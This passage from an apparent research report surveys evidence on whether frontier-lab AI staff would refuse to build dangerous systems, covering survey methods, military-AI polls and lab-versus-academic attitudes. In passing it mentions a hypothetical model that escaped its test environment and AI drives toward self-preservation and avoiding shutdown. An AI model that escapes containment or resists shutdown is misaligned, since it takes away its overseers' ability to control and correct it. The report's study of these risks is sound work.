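This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 400 people and counts that typically vary by about one, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so the 30% could easily be 10% or 50%. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) adds that list experiments often fail, and that the estimate is generally biased if some people misreport.

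A double list experiment recovers some of the precision. Everyone sees two lists, and the sensitive statement appears in the first list for half of them and in the second for the rest, so every respondent contributes to both sides of the comparison. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this design to ask online survey participants whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. They asked 504 people directly and gave double lists to 1,996 others. Comparing the two groups is a sensible way to find out how much people hide, but nearly 2,000 respondents would be a large part of the technical staff of the frontier labs. Sehgal and colleagues also point out that their statement didn't distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of AI, an ambiguity that the privacy of a list experiment doesn't fix.

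Randomised response instead uses chance to hide each person's answer. Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, trace the idea to the statistician Stanley Warner. In one simple version, each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say "yes" regardless. An employer who saw a "yes" could not tell whether the employee had answered truthfully or had simply tossed tails.

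Suppose that 62% of 400 employees say "yes" when asked whether they would refuse to work on a certain system. The coin accounts for 50 percentage points. The other 12 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the share of employees who would refuse is

(0.62 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.24, or 24%.

The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400) / 0.50, or about 4.9 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 14% to 34%. Asking the same 400 people directly would give a standard error of about 2.1 points if they all told the truth. Fewer than 80 truthful direct answers would give the same precision as 400 answers using the coin.

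This version protects only people who say "yes", because anyone who says "no" must have got heads and be answering truthfully. That suits a survey in which it is dangerous to admit being willing to refuse, but it exposes an employee who is ashamed of being willing to carry on. A device that sometimes forces a "yes" and sometimes a "no" protects both, but makes the results even less precise.

Randomised response also works only if people follow the coin toss. If a tenth of those who got tails refused to say "yes" to something untrue, the share answering "yes" would fall from 62% to 57% and the estimate from 24% to 14%. The transgender discrimination study used lists partly for this reason, and also because people trust randomised response less and it is harder to run online. For a small workforce the choice is less clear, since lists usually need more respondents. Lab researchers may also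 understand better than most people why the coin protects them.

No one appears to have used either method on lab staff. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran list experiments on AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, not on the people who build them. Chupilkin added an obviously false statement to some lists, and the counts didn't rise, which showed that a longer list did not by itself produce a higher count. The same check would work well in a survey of employees.

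### A survey of frontier-lab employees

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has opened an anonymous survey to anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The survey has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension, and staff can also book an interview. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and what channels exist for disclosure. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

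Verifying where anonymous respondents work is difficult. AIWI plans to recruit through channels that give some indication of people's employers, look for odd patterns in how they complete the survey, and ask trivia questions that only insiders could answer. It then removes contradictory responses. The trivia may be less of an obstacle than it once was, since *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) found that AI tools can produce coherent and emotionally plausible accounts of experiences nobody had. The checks also seem to conflict with AIWI's promise of privacy. A cautious employee might notice that the survey page promises "no metadata collection" but further down says that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

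The results, once available, should help show what kinds of obstacles staff face, but they will be much weaker as estimates of how common those obstacles are. Anyone eligible can take part, so there is no list of invitees from which to calculate a response rate, and AIWI's public positions may attract employees who already have a complaint. For example, Karl Koch of AIWI criticised OpenAI over recent firings in an October 2026 article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. The published topics also don't include whether staff would refuse to build a system.

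Companies have a complete list of their employees, but employees have good reason to doubt that a survey run by their employer is anonymous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only xAI's safety framework mentioned surveying staff, and those surveys were about future capabilities and benchmark results.

### What a good survey of refusal would need

Ideally, an independent team would run the survey, and each lab would use its staff list to invite participants. The lab could give every technical employee a single-use code, distributed so that neither the lab nor the survey team could connect a code to a name. Employees could use the codes to prove they were eligible without answering trivia questions, and the team would know how many people had been invited.

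A survey of lab staff should spend its money on persuading a modest random sample to answer. If 900 of 1,500 invited employees respond and 30% of them say they would refuse, the true share among the 1,500 must lie between 18% and 58%. That range is wide, but it requires no assumptions about the people who didn't respond. An open link that drew 2,000 answers would not guarantee even a range that wide. AI Impacts has suggested paying some respondents far more than the usual $50 to see whether the extra people this brings in answer differently, an idea that is especially relevant to well-paid lab staff.

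The questions should avoid the word "dangerous", because staff rarely apply it to their own project. They should describe a particular system and the evidence about it, such as a model that has escaped its test environment twice and whose next version would have ten times the computing power. They should also specify what refusing would involve, because asking for a transfer is much easier than resigning before one's shares vest. A survey that combines the two will mostly measure willingness to ask for a transfer.

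Two details are worth varying at random between respondents: whether rival labs have stopped too, and how much respondents would lose by refusing. Varying these would show whether people would hold back alone or only if rivals did, and how quickly their willingness to refuse falls as the loss grows. There are too few employees to vary more. If half of the 900 answered a direct question and the other half used the coin method, the survey would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between the two methods only if the true gap was about 14 points or more. Splitting the direct group again by whether rivals had stopped would leave about 225 people on each side, enough to detect a difference of about 12 points or more with the same reliability.

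The same questionnaire should ask what staff have already done, with a question such as "In the last year, have you declined a task or left a project because you thought the work unsafe?" This is as sensitive as a question about the future and needs the same protection. The survey team should publish its wording and planned analysis before collecting answers, as AI Impacts did in 2023, and withhold results for any group so small that someone could be identified. Repeating the survey every year with the same wording would show whether events inside the labs had changed people's answers.

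## What researchers say they would do if asked to build something dangerous

No published survey appears to have asked frontier-lab staff whether they would refuse to build a system they thought dangerous. The closest evidence is seven years old and concerns military work. In September and October 2019, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, partly about what they would do if their own organisation took up such work.

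Each respondent considered two of three applications, chosen at random: lethal autonomous weapons, which can select a target and fire by themselves once a person has activated them; surveillance tools for intelligence agencies; and logistics software for storing and moving military supplies. For each application, respondents first said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on it. Those who were opposed then ticked, on a list, any actions they would take if their organisation decided to do this research. The table shows the results as shares of everyone who considered each application.

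| Application | Strongly oppose others working on it | Would avoid the project | Would resign or threaten to | Would speak out publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58.2% | 54.8% | 30.9% | 25.3% |
| Surveillance | 20.1% | 29.4% | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| Military logistics | 6.0% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Among researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons, Zhang and colleagues found that 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. The 31% in the table is the better guide to researchers in general, because it includes people who had no objection to the work.

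Opponents of each project were about equally ready to avoid working on it, at 75% for weapons, 74% for surveillance and 73% for logistics. Their readiness to resign or threaten to resign varied much more, from 42% for weapons to 27% for surveillance and 18% for logistics. The last figure represents only about seven people out of 40, but anyone who objects even to military logistics is probably a firm opponent of military work, and few of them would risk their job over it. Researchers seem ready to avoid a project they dislike, but to take a personal risk only if they think it is very bad. Avoiding a project also does little to hinder the organisation if it can give the work to someone else.

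The 31% figure probably overestimates how many would leave. The questionnaire made "resign or threaten to resign" a single option, and threatening to resign is easier than resigning. It did not mention lost pay, and respondents could tick as many actions as they liked. About 80% of them worked in universities and a third were PhD students, so many were turning down work that their employer was unlikely to offer them.

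Respondents were more willing to approve of caution in general than to promise a sacrifice. Of the whole sample, 68% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, close to the 70% that AI Impacts found four years later. About 59% thought research institutions should hold serious ethical discussions before publishing potentially harmful work, and possibly withhold parts of it. A similar share supported Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images, and only 9% opposed it. Nearly twice as many researchers supported that decision as said they would risk their own jobs over autonomous weapons.

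### Company staff and the Pentagon

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, put similar questions to people in industry. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports 160 replies from about 4,000 employees with AI skills at US companies. The response rate was low, so the percentages are rough. About 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

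The survey also included a small experiment in which Aiken and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of five descriptions of a Pentagon contract and asked whether they would work on it. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing. Of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, 42% (eight people) were willing. With so few respondents, the true share for the headsets could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* later compared these results with another survey. Most technology professionals in both surveys were willing to work on Pentagon projects, and their views depended on how the military would use the technology.

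If their employer bid for the contract, respondents most often said they would avoid working on the battlefield projects. Resigning or threatening to resign was among the least common responses overall. But in the 2019 survey, it was more popular than public protest when the project was autonomous weapons. The difference may be because company staff have more to lose by resigning, or because a headset is much easier to accept than a weapon that chooses its own targets. The two surveys can't separate these explanations.

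People can object only to work whose purpose they know. Almost all of CSET's respondents said they regularly thought about the possible consequences of the technology they worked on, but only 31% knew more than half of the time who was paying for their projects, including 17% who always knew.

### From weapons to general AI

Weapons are meant to do harm, and anyone who joins a weapons project knows this. A general AI system would cause a catastrophe only if it malfunctioned or someone misused it, and researchers disagree about how likely that is. The same system might also help to cure diseases, so frontier labs can routinely offer their staff the prospect of a global benefit. In the CSET survey, the prospect of such a benefit, such as humanitarian relief, was the factor most likely to make people willing to do Pentagon work, including people who felt negative about it.

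For these reasons, the answers about autonomous weapons probably overstate how many researchers would refuse to build a dangerous general system. The answers about surveillance may be a better guide, because surveillance also has both harmful and legitimate uses, and only 11% said they would resign or threaten to resign over it. However, some researchers fear that general AI could cause a catastrophe far worse than any single weapon could, and that would reach their own families. A researcher convinced that this was coming would have a stronger reason to refuse than most opponents of weapons have. The number who would refuse therefore depends heavily on how many would be convinced before the system existed, when the evidence was still open to dispute.

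The survey of AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive and feel, gives some idea of how researchers regard a system that is contested but not meant to do harm. Only 17% of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build such AI, and about 66% opposed a government ban. Among the American public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build it and 31% disagreed.

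Many researchers opposed a permanent ban despite seeing a danger. Dreksler and colleagues found that 46% of researchers thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 25% disagreed. Even if everyone who would rule out building such systems was among that 46%, that leaves 29% of researchers who saw the extra danger but did not say that developers should never build them. This comparison is approximate because each respondent saw a random seven of 14 statements.

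The result suggests that few researchers would accept a permanent ban on a type of AI merely because it carried additional risk. It does not show that they would build such a system whatever the risk. Someone who wanted to wait 20 years for better safeguards would have to disagree with a statement with the word "never" in it, and a system can be more dangerous than another and still be fairly safe.

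Frontier-lab employees would also face a harder choice than respondents to the military surveys. Those respondents imagined an employer adding a military project to its other work, so they could work on something else. At a frontier lab, general AI is the main product. An employee who wanted nothing to do with it would usually have to leave, and one who moved to safety research might still help make the next model possible. The 55% who said they would avoid a weapons project is therefore a poor guide to how many lab staff would stop contributing to a dangerous model.

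*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on an online forum, lists several reasons why worried staff might keep working. They may believe their part of the work is harmless or that the benefits outweigh the risks. Some can't afford to lose their income. Foreign employees on H-1B visas, a common US work permit, have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their job. The proposal also argues that many researchers continue because they feel powerless to change anything alone.

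As a remedy, it suggests that employees promise to stop capability research for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier lab make the same promise. They could keep the promise by taking leave or by working only on safety. Before collecting pledges, organisers would survey lab staff to find out whether they would accept any version of the pledge and what the obstacles were.

A survey of this kind would be useful even if most people declined. If many researchers would stop together but not alone, the main obstacle would be coordination, and a pledge or an agreement between companies might remove it. If few would stop even together, governments would have less reason to rely on the profession to restrain itself. But a pledge would not solve problems with visas or lost pay, and staff at one lab could block it for everyone by not signing.

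### How often people do what they say

Experiments in psychology suggest that people act on their intentions only some of the time. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments in which a treatment strengthened one group's intention to do something. On average, the treatments shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36, a little over half as much. If a campaign persuaded more lab staff to say they would refuse dangerous work, actual refusals would therefore probably increase by less.

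People also tend to do less than they intend. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, a meta-analysis of studies of exercise, puts the gap between intention and behaviour at 48% and attributes it to people who intended to exercise but did not. If refusal works the same way, surveys will overestimate it. But people may skip exercise because they are tired or forget, while an employee who decides against resigning has usually thought about it. Exercise also takes repeated effort, while resigning takes a single act.

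An experiment by the psychologists Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, published in 2012, more closely resembles being given an unethical order at work. They brought 149 students at VU University Amsterdam into a laboratory one at a time. A stern experimenter described a study of sensory deprivation, which the students didn't know was invented. He said that participants had panicked, that some had hallucinated, and that two had asked to stop but he had not let them. He then told each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part in a new round, and not to mention the ill effects.

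The experimenter left each student alone for three minutes to think, then for seven minutes in another room to write. That room had forms for reporting the study anonymously to a research ethics committee. The psychologists also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves (138 students) | Predicted for the average student | Did it (149 students) |
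|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Although 96% predicted that they would refuse or report the study, only about 24% of those in the laboratory did either. Students expected less of their peers than of themselves, but still greatly overestimated how many would refuse or report. Nine of the 14 who reported the study had also written the message, so only 26 of the 149 refused to write it. An AI lab employee could likewise complain about a model while continuing to build it.

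Those who disobeyed did not differ significantly from the others on any of six personality traits. The groups were too small to rule out modest differences, but the result counts against the idea that a lab could ensure restraint by hiring people of good character.

The Amsterdam students had almost nothing to lose by refusing. They received €7 or course credit, and were told during the consent procedure that they could withdraw without penalty. Lab staff could lose far more, so one might expect even fewer of them to refuse. But the students had only minutes to decide, alone with an authority figure they had just met. An AI researcher can spend months considering a decision, discuss it with colleagues and look for another job first, which might make refusal more likely. No experiment shows which of these differences matters more.

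In the weapons survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to. If they followed through at the 52% rate found in the exercise studies, about 16% would do so. In the Amsterdam experiment, about a quarter as many people defied the experimenter as had predicted it, and at that rate the share would be about 8%. These figures give a sense of the possible scale but are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the follow-through rate among people with a career at stake.

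A British survey of past conduct is more encouraging. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports an Ipsos MORI poll of 1,010 technology workers. Among those in AI, 59% had seen a decision about a product that they thought could harm people or society, and 27% of them said they had left their company as a result. Among all technology workers, 28% had seen such a decision, and 18% of them had left. Only 10% of those who had seen one did nothing.

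These figures suggest that leaving a job over conscience isn't as rare as the Amsterdam experiment might suggest, but they should be read with caution. Only 53 people in the entire poll had left a job for this reason, so the figure for AI rests on even fewer. People often leave for several reasons and may remember the most honourable one. The harms ranged from addictive features to poor testing, and someone who leaves an unpleasant product for an equally well-paid job elsewhere has given up much less than someone who abandons a career in AI. Of those who had seen a harmful decision, 29% said they had reported it to an outside body, a share so high that some probably interpreted the question loosely.

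Speaking up can make resignation unnecessary if managers respond. In the British poll, 79% of those who reported a concern, and 93% of the AI workers who did, said it had ended satisfactorily. More recent interviews are less reassuring. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes engineers at technology companies, banks and other organisations who recognised ethical problems and could name the safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority or support to introduce them. Some said that raising concerns was professionally damaging. *Call on AI Companies* quotes a frontier-lab insider who expected a formal report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. An employee in that position might drop an objection long before having to choose between building a system and resigning.

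Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, used a public database of incidents and a survey of practitioners to study AI systems that organisations had abandoned or decided not to build. They found that the reasons often had little to do with ethics and included cost, poor data, legal risk and changes in strategy. So a cancelled model doesn't by itself show that anyone at the lab refused to build it.

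## How attitudes differ by employer, role and country

Most respondents in the large surveys were academics, so the averages are a poor guide to what frontier labs will do if lab staff think differently. Several smaller studies that compare groups suggest that lab staff take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously than academics do. But these studies included a few dozen lab employees at most, and the research teams hand-picked many of them.

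### Safety researchers and the rest of the field

Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the results for six of them. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

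| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
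| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, since 77% agreed with one and 43% agreed with the other, that the risks are overstated. Field still treats the 77% as a consensus.

The group averages come from very few people. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and the industry averages are consistent with 14 respondents. The gap between safety researchers and academics on whether the risks are overstated is still too large to put down to chance, though the gap between academics and industry could be due to chance. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship on AI risk through which Field ran the survey. People rarely join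 such a programme if they think the danger is exaggerated, so the survey was almost bound to find a gap between them and the academics.

Field's explanation is that experts hold one of two pictures of AI. Some see it as a tool that people can control, and tend to think the risks are overstated and an off switch will always work. Others expect advanced systems to act as agents with their own drives, such as self-preservation. Field found that people with the first picture knew less about safety research. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Of all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding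 shutdown. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them.

That conclusion is doubtful. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field's own experiment gives some support to this. Respondents were randomly assigned one of four short texts, three warning about AI or technology in general and one news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. A five-minute reading is a weak test, but in 2022 interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers, those who had heard of AI alignment were also only slightly more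 likely to accept the case for worrying about it. Among interviewees who answered a follow-up months later, about half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

People who lead work on catastrophic risk give much higher estimates of that risk than AI researchers as a whole. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for such people asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. The median was 25%, five times the median AI Impacts found among AI researchers in 2023. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the summit question covered every cause, including nuclear war. The organisers had also invited people who already treated these risks as their life's work.

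Even people who agree about the danger disagree about restraint. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. When asked about their movement's mistakes, some said that supporting the leading AI companies had encouraged a race, while others said that campaigning for a pause had been unhelpful.

### Frontier labs and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest worked at other companies or non-profits. Ten of the 25 were recruited through recommendations and personal contacts, some from a training programme for AI safety researchers.

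Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up every other danger. In 17, people feared that progress would outrun society's ability to understand or control it. These counts don't represent the profession, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on the subject or thought hard about it. Looking back in August 2026, Field wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at the top companies worried more about automating their own job than any other. Some of that worry is about ordinary redundancy, as six of the interviews touched on people losing their jobs or their relevance.

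Lab staff mostly saw a clear path from steady improvement in coding to AI that could do AI research. Academics more often expected serious obstacles, and one PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field. But the groups overlapped. A professor saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does, and a lab scientist expected gradual change instead of a sudden explosion. Field and colleagues had Claude sort the transcripts into categories for these comparisons, and only one author developed the themes, so another reader might have placed some people differently.

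The participants were split on red lines. One objection was that a threshold precise enough to enforce, such as a benchmark score, would no longer reflect the risk that people cared about. Others thought verification would be a "nightmare", or that a line drawn too early would block useful work. Field and colleagues report that almost all participants favoured transparency measures such as mandatory reporting, but that only five clearly preferred these to fixed thresholds. The preference matters for restraint because reporting requirements would let a lab keep building where a red line would require it to stop.

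An older survey also found lab staff more cautious than academics. In 2023, *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, asked 92 experts whether AGI labs should adopt 50 safety practices, and 51 replied. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.54 among lab staff, 1.36 among people in civil society and 1.16 among academics. Pausing development if "sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" ranked 16th of the 50 practices by average agreement. Practices that would hold a lab back before a danger was detected ranked lower, though they still had more supporters than opponents. Increasing the computing power of the largest training runs only gradually came 41st, and not releasing models much more capable than existing ones came 49th.

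Schuett and colleagues chose experts in AI safety and governance, so their lab respondents were not typical of lab staff. Of the 33 participants who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, and many of these were known for safety or governance work. The survey may therefore have measured a difference between roles as much as one between employers.

When surveys group all companies together as "industry", the pattern disappears or reverses. Field's 14 industry respondents were, if anything, the most likely to call the risks overstated, and in the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much. Most firms that employ AI researchers are far from the frontier. The greater concern seems to be specific to frontier labs, or to the employees there who agree to talk about risk.

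The Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that American AI experts at universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly. Academics who think an intelligence explosion is far-fetched may still trust AI companies less than experts in industry do.

### Why the labs and the universities disagree

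One explanation is experience, since lab staff use models before anyone else and some have watched predicted obstacles disappear one after another. A former lab scientist told Field and colleagues that co-workers could look back at arguments made two or four years earlier and see that they "just turned out to be false". If experience is the main cause, academics should move toward the lab staff's view as the same abilities reach the public. At least one has moved in that direction. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI designing better AI was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, but that the abilities of today's systems make it seem plausible. Repeating the question AI Impacts asked in 2023 about runaway acceleration would be a better test.

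Alternatively, the labs may attract people who already believe. Participants said "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier companies. If that is the explanation, new employees should be about as concerned on their first day as colleagues who have been there for years. No one appears to have published data on this.

More sceptical participants pointed to financial incentives, since labs answer to investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. These incentives better explain lab staff's confidence in rapid progress than their fear, because talk of extinction invites regulation. Some critics reply that such talk effectively advertises a powerful product. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, rejected that reading in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces: "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon wrote that many executives and senior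 researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

If employers' interests were inflating the fear, it should fade after people leave. Some prominent former employees remain very worried. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. But journalists hear from the most alarmed former employees, and people who left for unrelated reasons are unlikely to publish an estimate. The four former lab employees in the interviews had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was, but four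 people are too few to settle anything.

Academic culture may also discourage concern. AI has a long history of broken promises, and peer review rewards criticism. One participant said that an academic who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lab leaders encourage such talk, so researchers at the labs probably feel the opposite pressure. Field and colleagues' participants generally said that their coworkers shared their views. If academics are keeping quiet about their fears, they should express more concern anonymously than under their own names. The anonymous AI Impacts survey found plenty of concern, but it didn't compare respondents' answers with their public statements.

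Researchers could distinguish most of these explanations by questioning the same people when they apply for a lab job, a year later, and after they leave. Rejected applicants would be an especially useful comparison, because they presumably share the enthusiasm of those who were hired but would not have seen unreleased models or absorbed the labs' culture. If the two groups' views diverged, something inside the labs would be responsible.

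### Seniority, role and company

In the AI Impacts survey, researchers with many citations were about as worried as everyone else. No survey has made the same comparison within frontier labs, and the interviews don't allow one. All seven current lab employees interviewed were research scientists, while five of the nine academics were PhD students, so part of the apparent difference between labs and universities could be due to career stage.

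Individual statements show only that some senior staff and capability researchers are worried. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote in September 2026, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", and added that he wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Coxon did capability research too. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Capability researchers are probably less worried than their safety colleagues at the same lab, but nobody has measured this.

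Evidence on differences among companies is just as thin. Field and colleagues withheld the names of participants' employers to keep them anonymous, and other surveys include very few people from each company. The nine experts whose warnings Zeteo collected after Coxon's resignation included people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff at Meta and xAI may be less worried or less free to speak, or reporters may call them less often. Field notes that LeCun, formerly of Meta, has put the risk at effectively zero, but one prominent person's view, whether sceptical or pessimistic, doesn't show what a company's staff think.

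### China and Europe

No survey seems to have asked staff at Chinese frontier companies about catastrophic risk. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and wanted to make money. The same professor expected AI companies to remove humans from research as soon as humans became the bottleneck, so at least one academic in China takes the prospect seriously. Participants with experience of Europe, mostly Germany and Britain, described similar scepticism there. These are secondhand accounts from a handful of people, and Field and colleagues call them speculative.

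Published statements from China are more mixed. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collected remarks by Chinese scholars and officials and found that an influential minority of scholars had expressed concern about existential risk. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. These quotations show that such views are respectable in China, but not how common they are among engineers.

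The closest Chinese survey covers students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm (*Survey*, 2024). Another version of *Survey* reports that surveillance worried them most, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. About 61% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Some of these students will join Chinese labs, but students at elite universities can be a poor guide even to opinion in their own country. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that around 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023.

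People with first degrees in Asia gave AI Impacts somewhat higher estimates of extinction risk, which is evidence against the idea that Asian researchers are less worried. But Asia is much larger than China, and many of these people may have been working in America.

Chinese reactions to proposals for a slowdown are even weaker evidence of what researchers think, because a Chinese engineer could distrust an American proposal and still fear the technology. When American labs called for a slowdown in September 2026, the response from China was to label it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A commentary from CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, argues that cooperation on AI safety serves both countries.

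### Worried people who keep building

In September 2026, Huo (2026) asked, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*? *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that after Coxon resigned, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

Selection partly explains why people at frontier labs report a lot of concern about AI and continue to build it. People who think AI will never amount to much have little reason to join a frontier lab, and people who think it too dangerous to build stay away or leave. Those who remain believe that AI will be extremely powerful and that building it is acceptable, and they need not be greedy or dishonest to act on those beliefs. Few refusals would be expected from such a workforce, because many of the people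 most likely to refuse would never have joined.

People who believe AI will be powerful also expect greater benefits and greater harms from it. A researcher who expects AI to cure most diseases but sees a 10% chance of disaster may think the risk worth taking. An academic who expects AI to be a moderately useful tool has less to hope for or fear from it.

Many lab staff give a different reason, which is that someone else will build the system anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if their own lab builds a system, 25% if a less careful rival builds it instead, and zero if nobody does. Building is then the safer choice only if the rival is more than 80% likely to go ahead when the lab stops (0.20 / 0.25). If that likelihood is 90%, stopping leaves a 22.5% risk of catastrophe, compared with 20% from building. If it is 50%, stopping leaves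 a 12.5% risk. Two equally frightened colleagues could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about what a rival would do. Conitzer uses game theory to analyse a similar choice, in which two parties must each decide whether to start AI on improving itself.

Pay and career prospects may also explain why researchers stay in their jobs. In the Movchan poll of "AI workers" that Mousicos reported, 40% of those asked why they had kept quiet about a concern cited fear of losing equity, and 42% feared an industry blacklist. Those percentages are not very reliable, and keeping quiet about a concern is different from staying in a job. But people readily find principled reasons for doing what also pays them well, and a researcher may not know whether principle or pay is the stronger motive.

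These explanations predict different behaviour. Staff who build because rivals would do so anyway should be willing to stop if the rivals verifiably stopped. Those who think the benefits justify the risk would want to continue even then. *Pacing the Frontier* cites competitive pressure, which fits the first group, but someone who stayed for the money could also have signed it. If money keeps worried staff in their jobs, resignations should rise soon after shares vest or employees become free to sell them. The labs already have the records to check this.

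## Petitions and open letters signed by lab staff

Signing an open letter is riskier for an employee than answering an anonymous survey, because managers and colleagues can see the name, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job. The risk depends on what the letter demands and whether the employer objects. Lab staff have signed five prominent letters about the dangers of AI since 2023, not counting letters about military work.

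### Four letters before 2026

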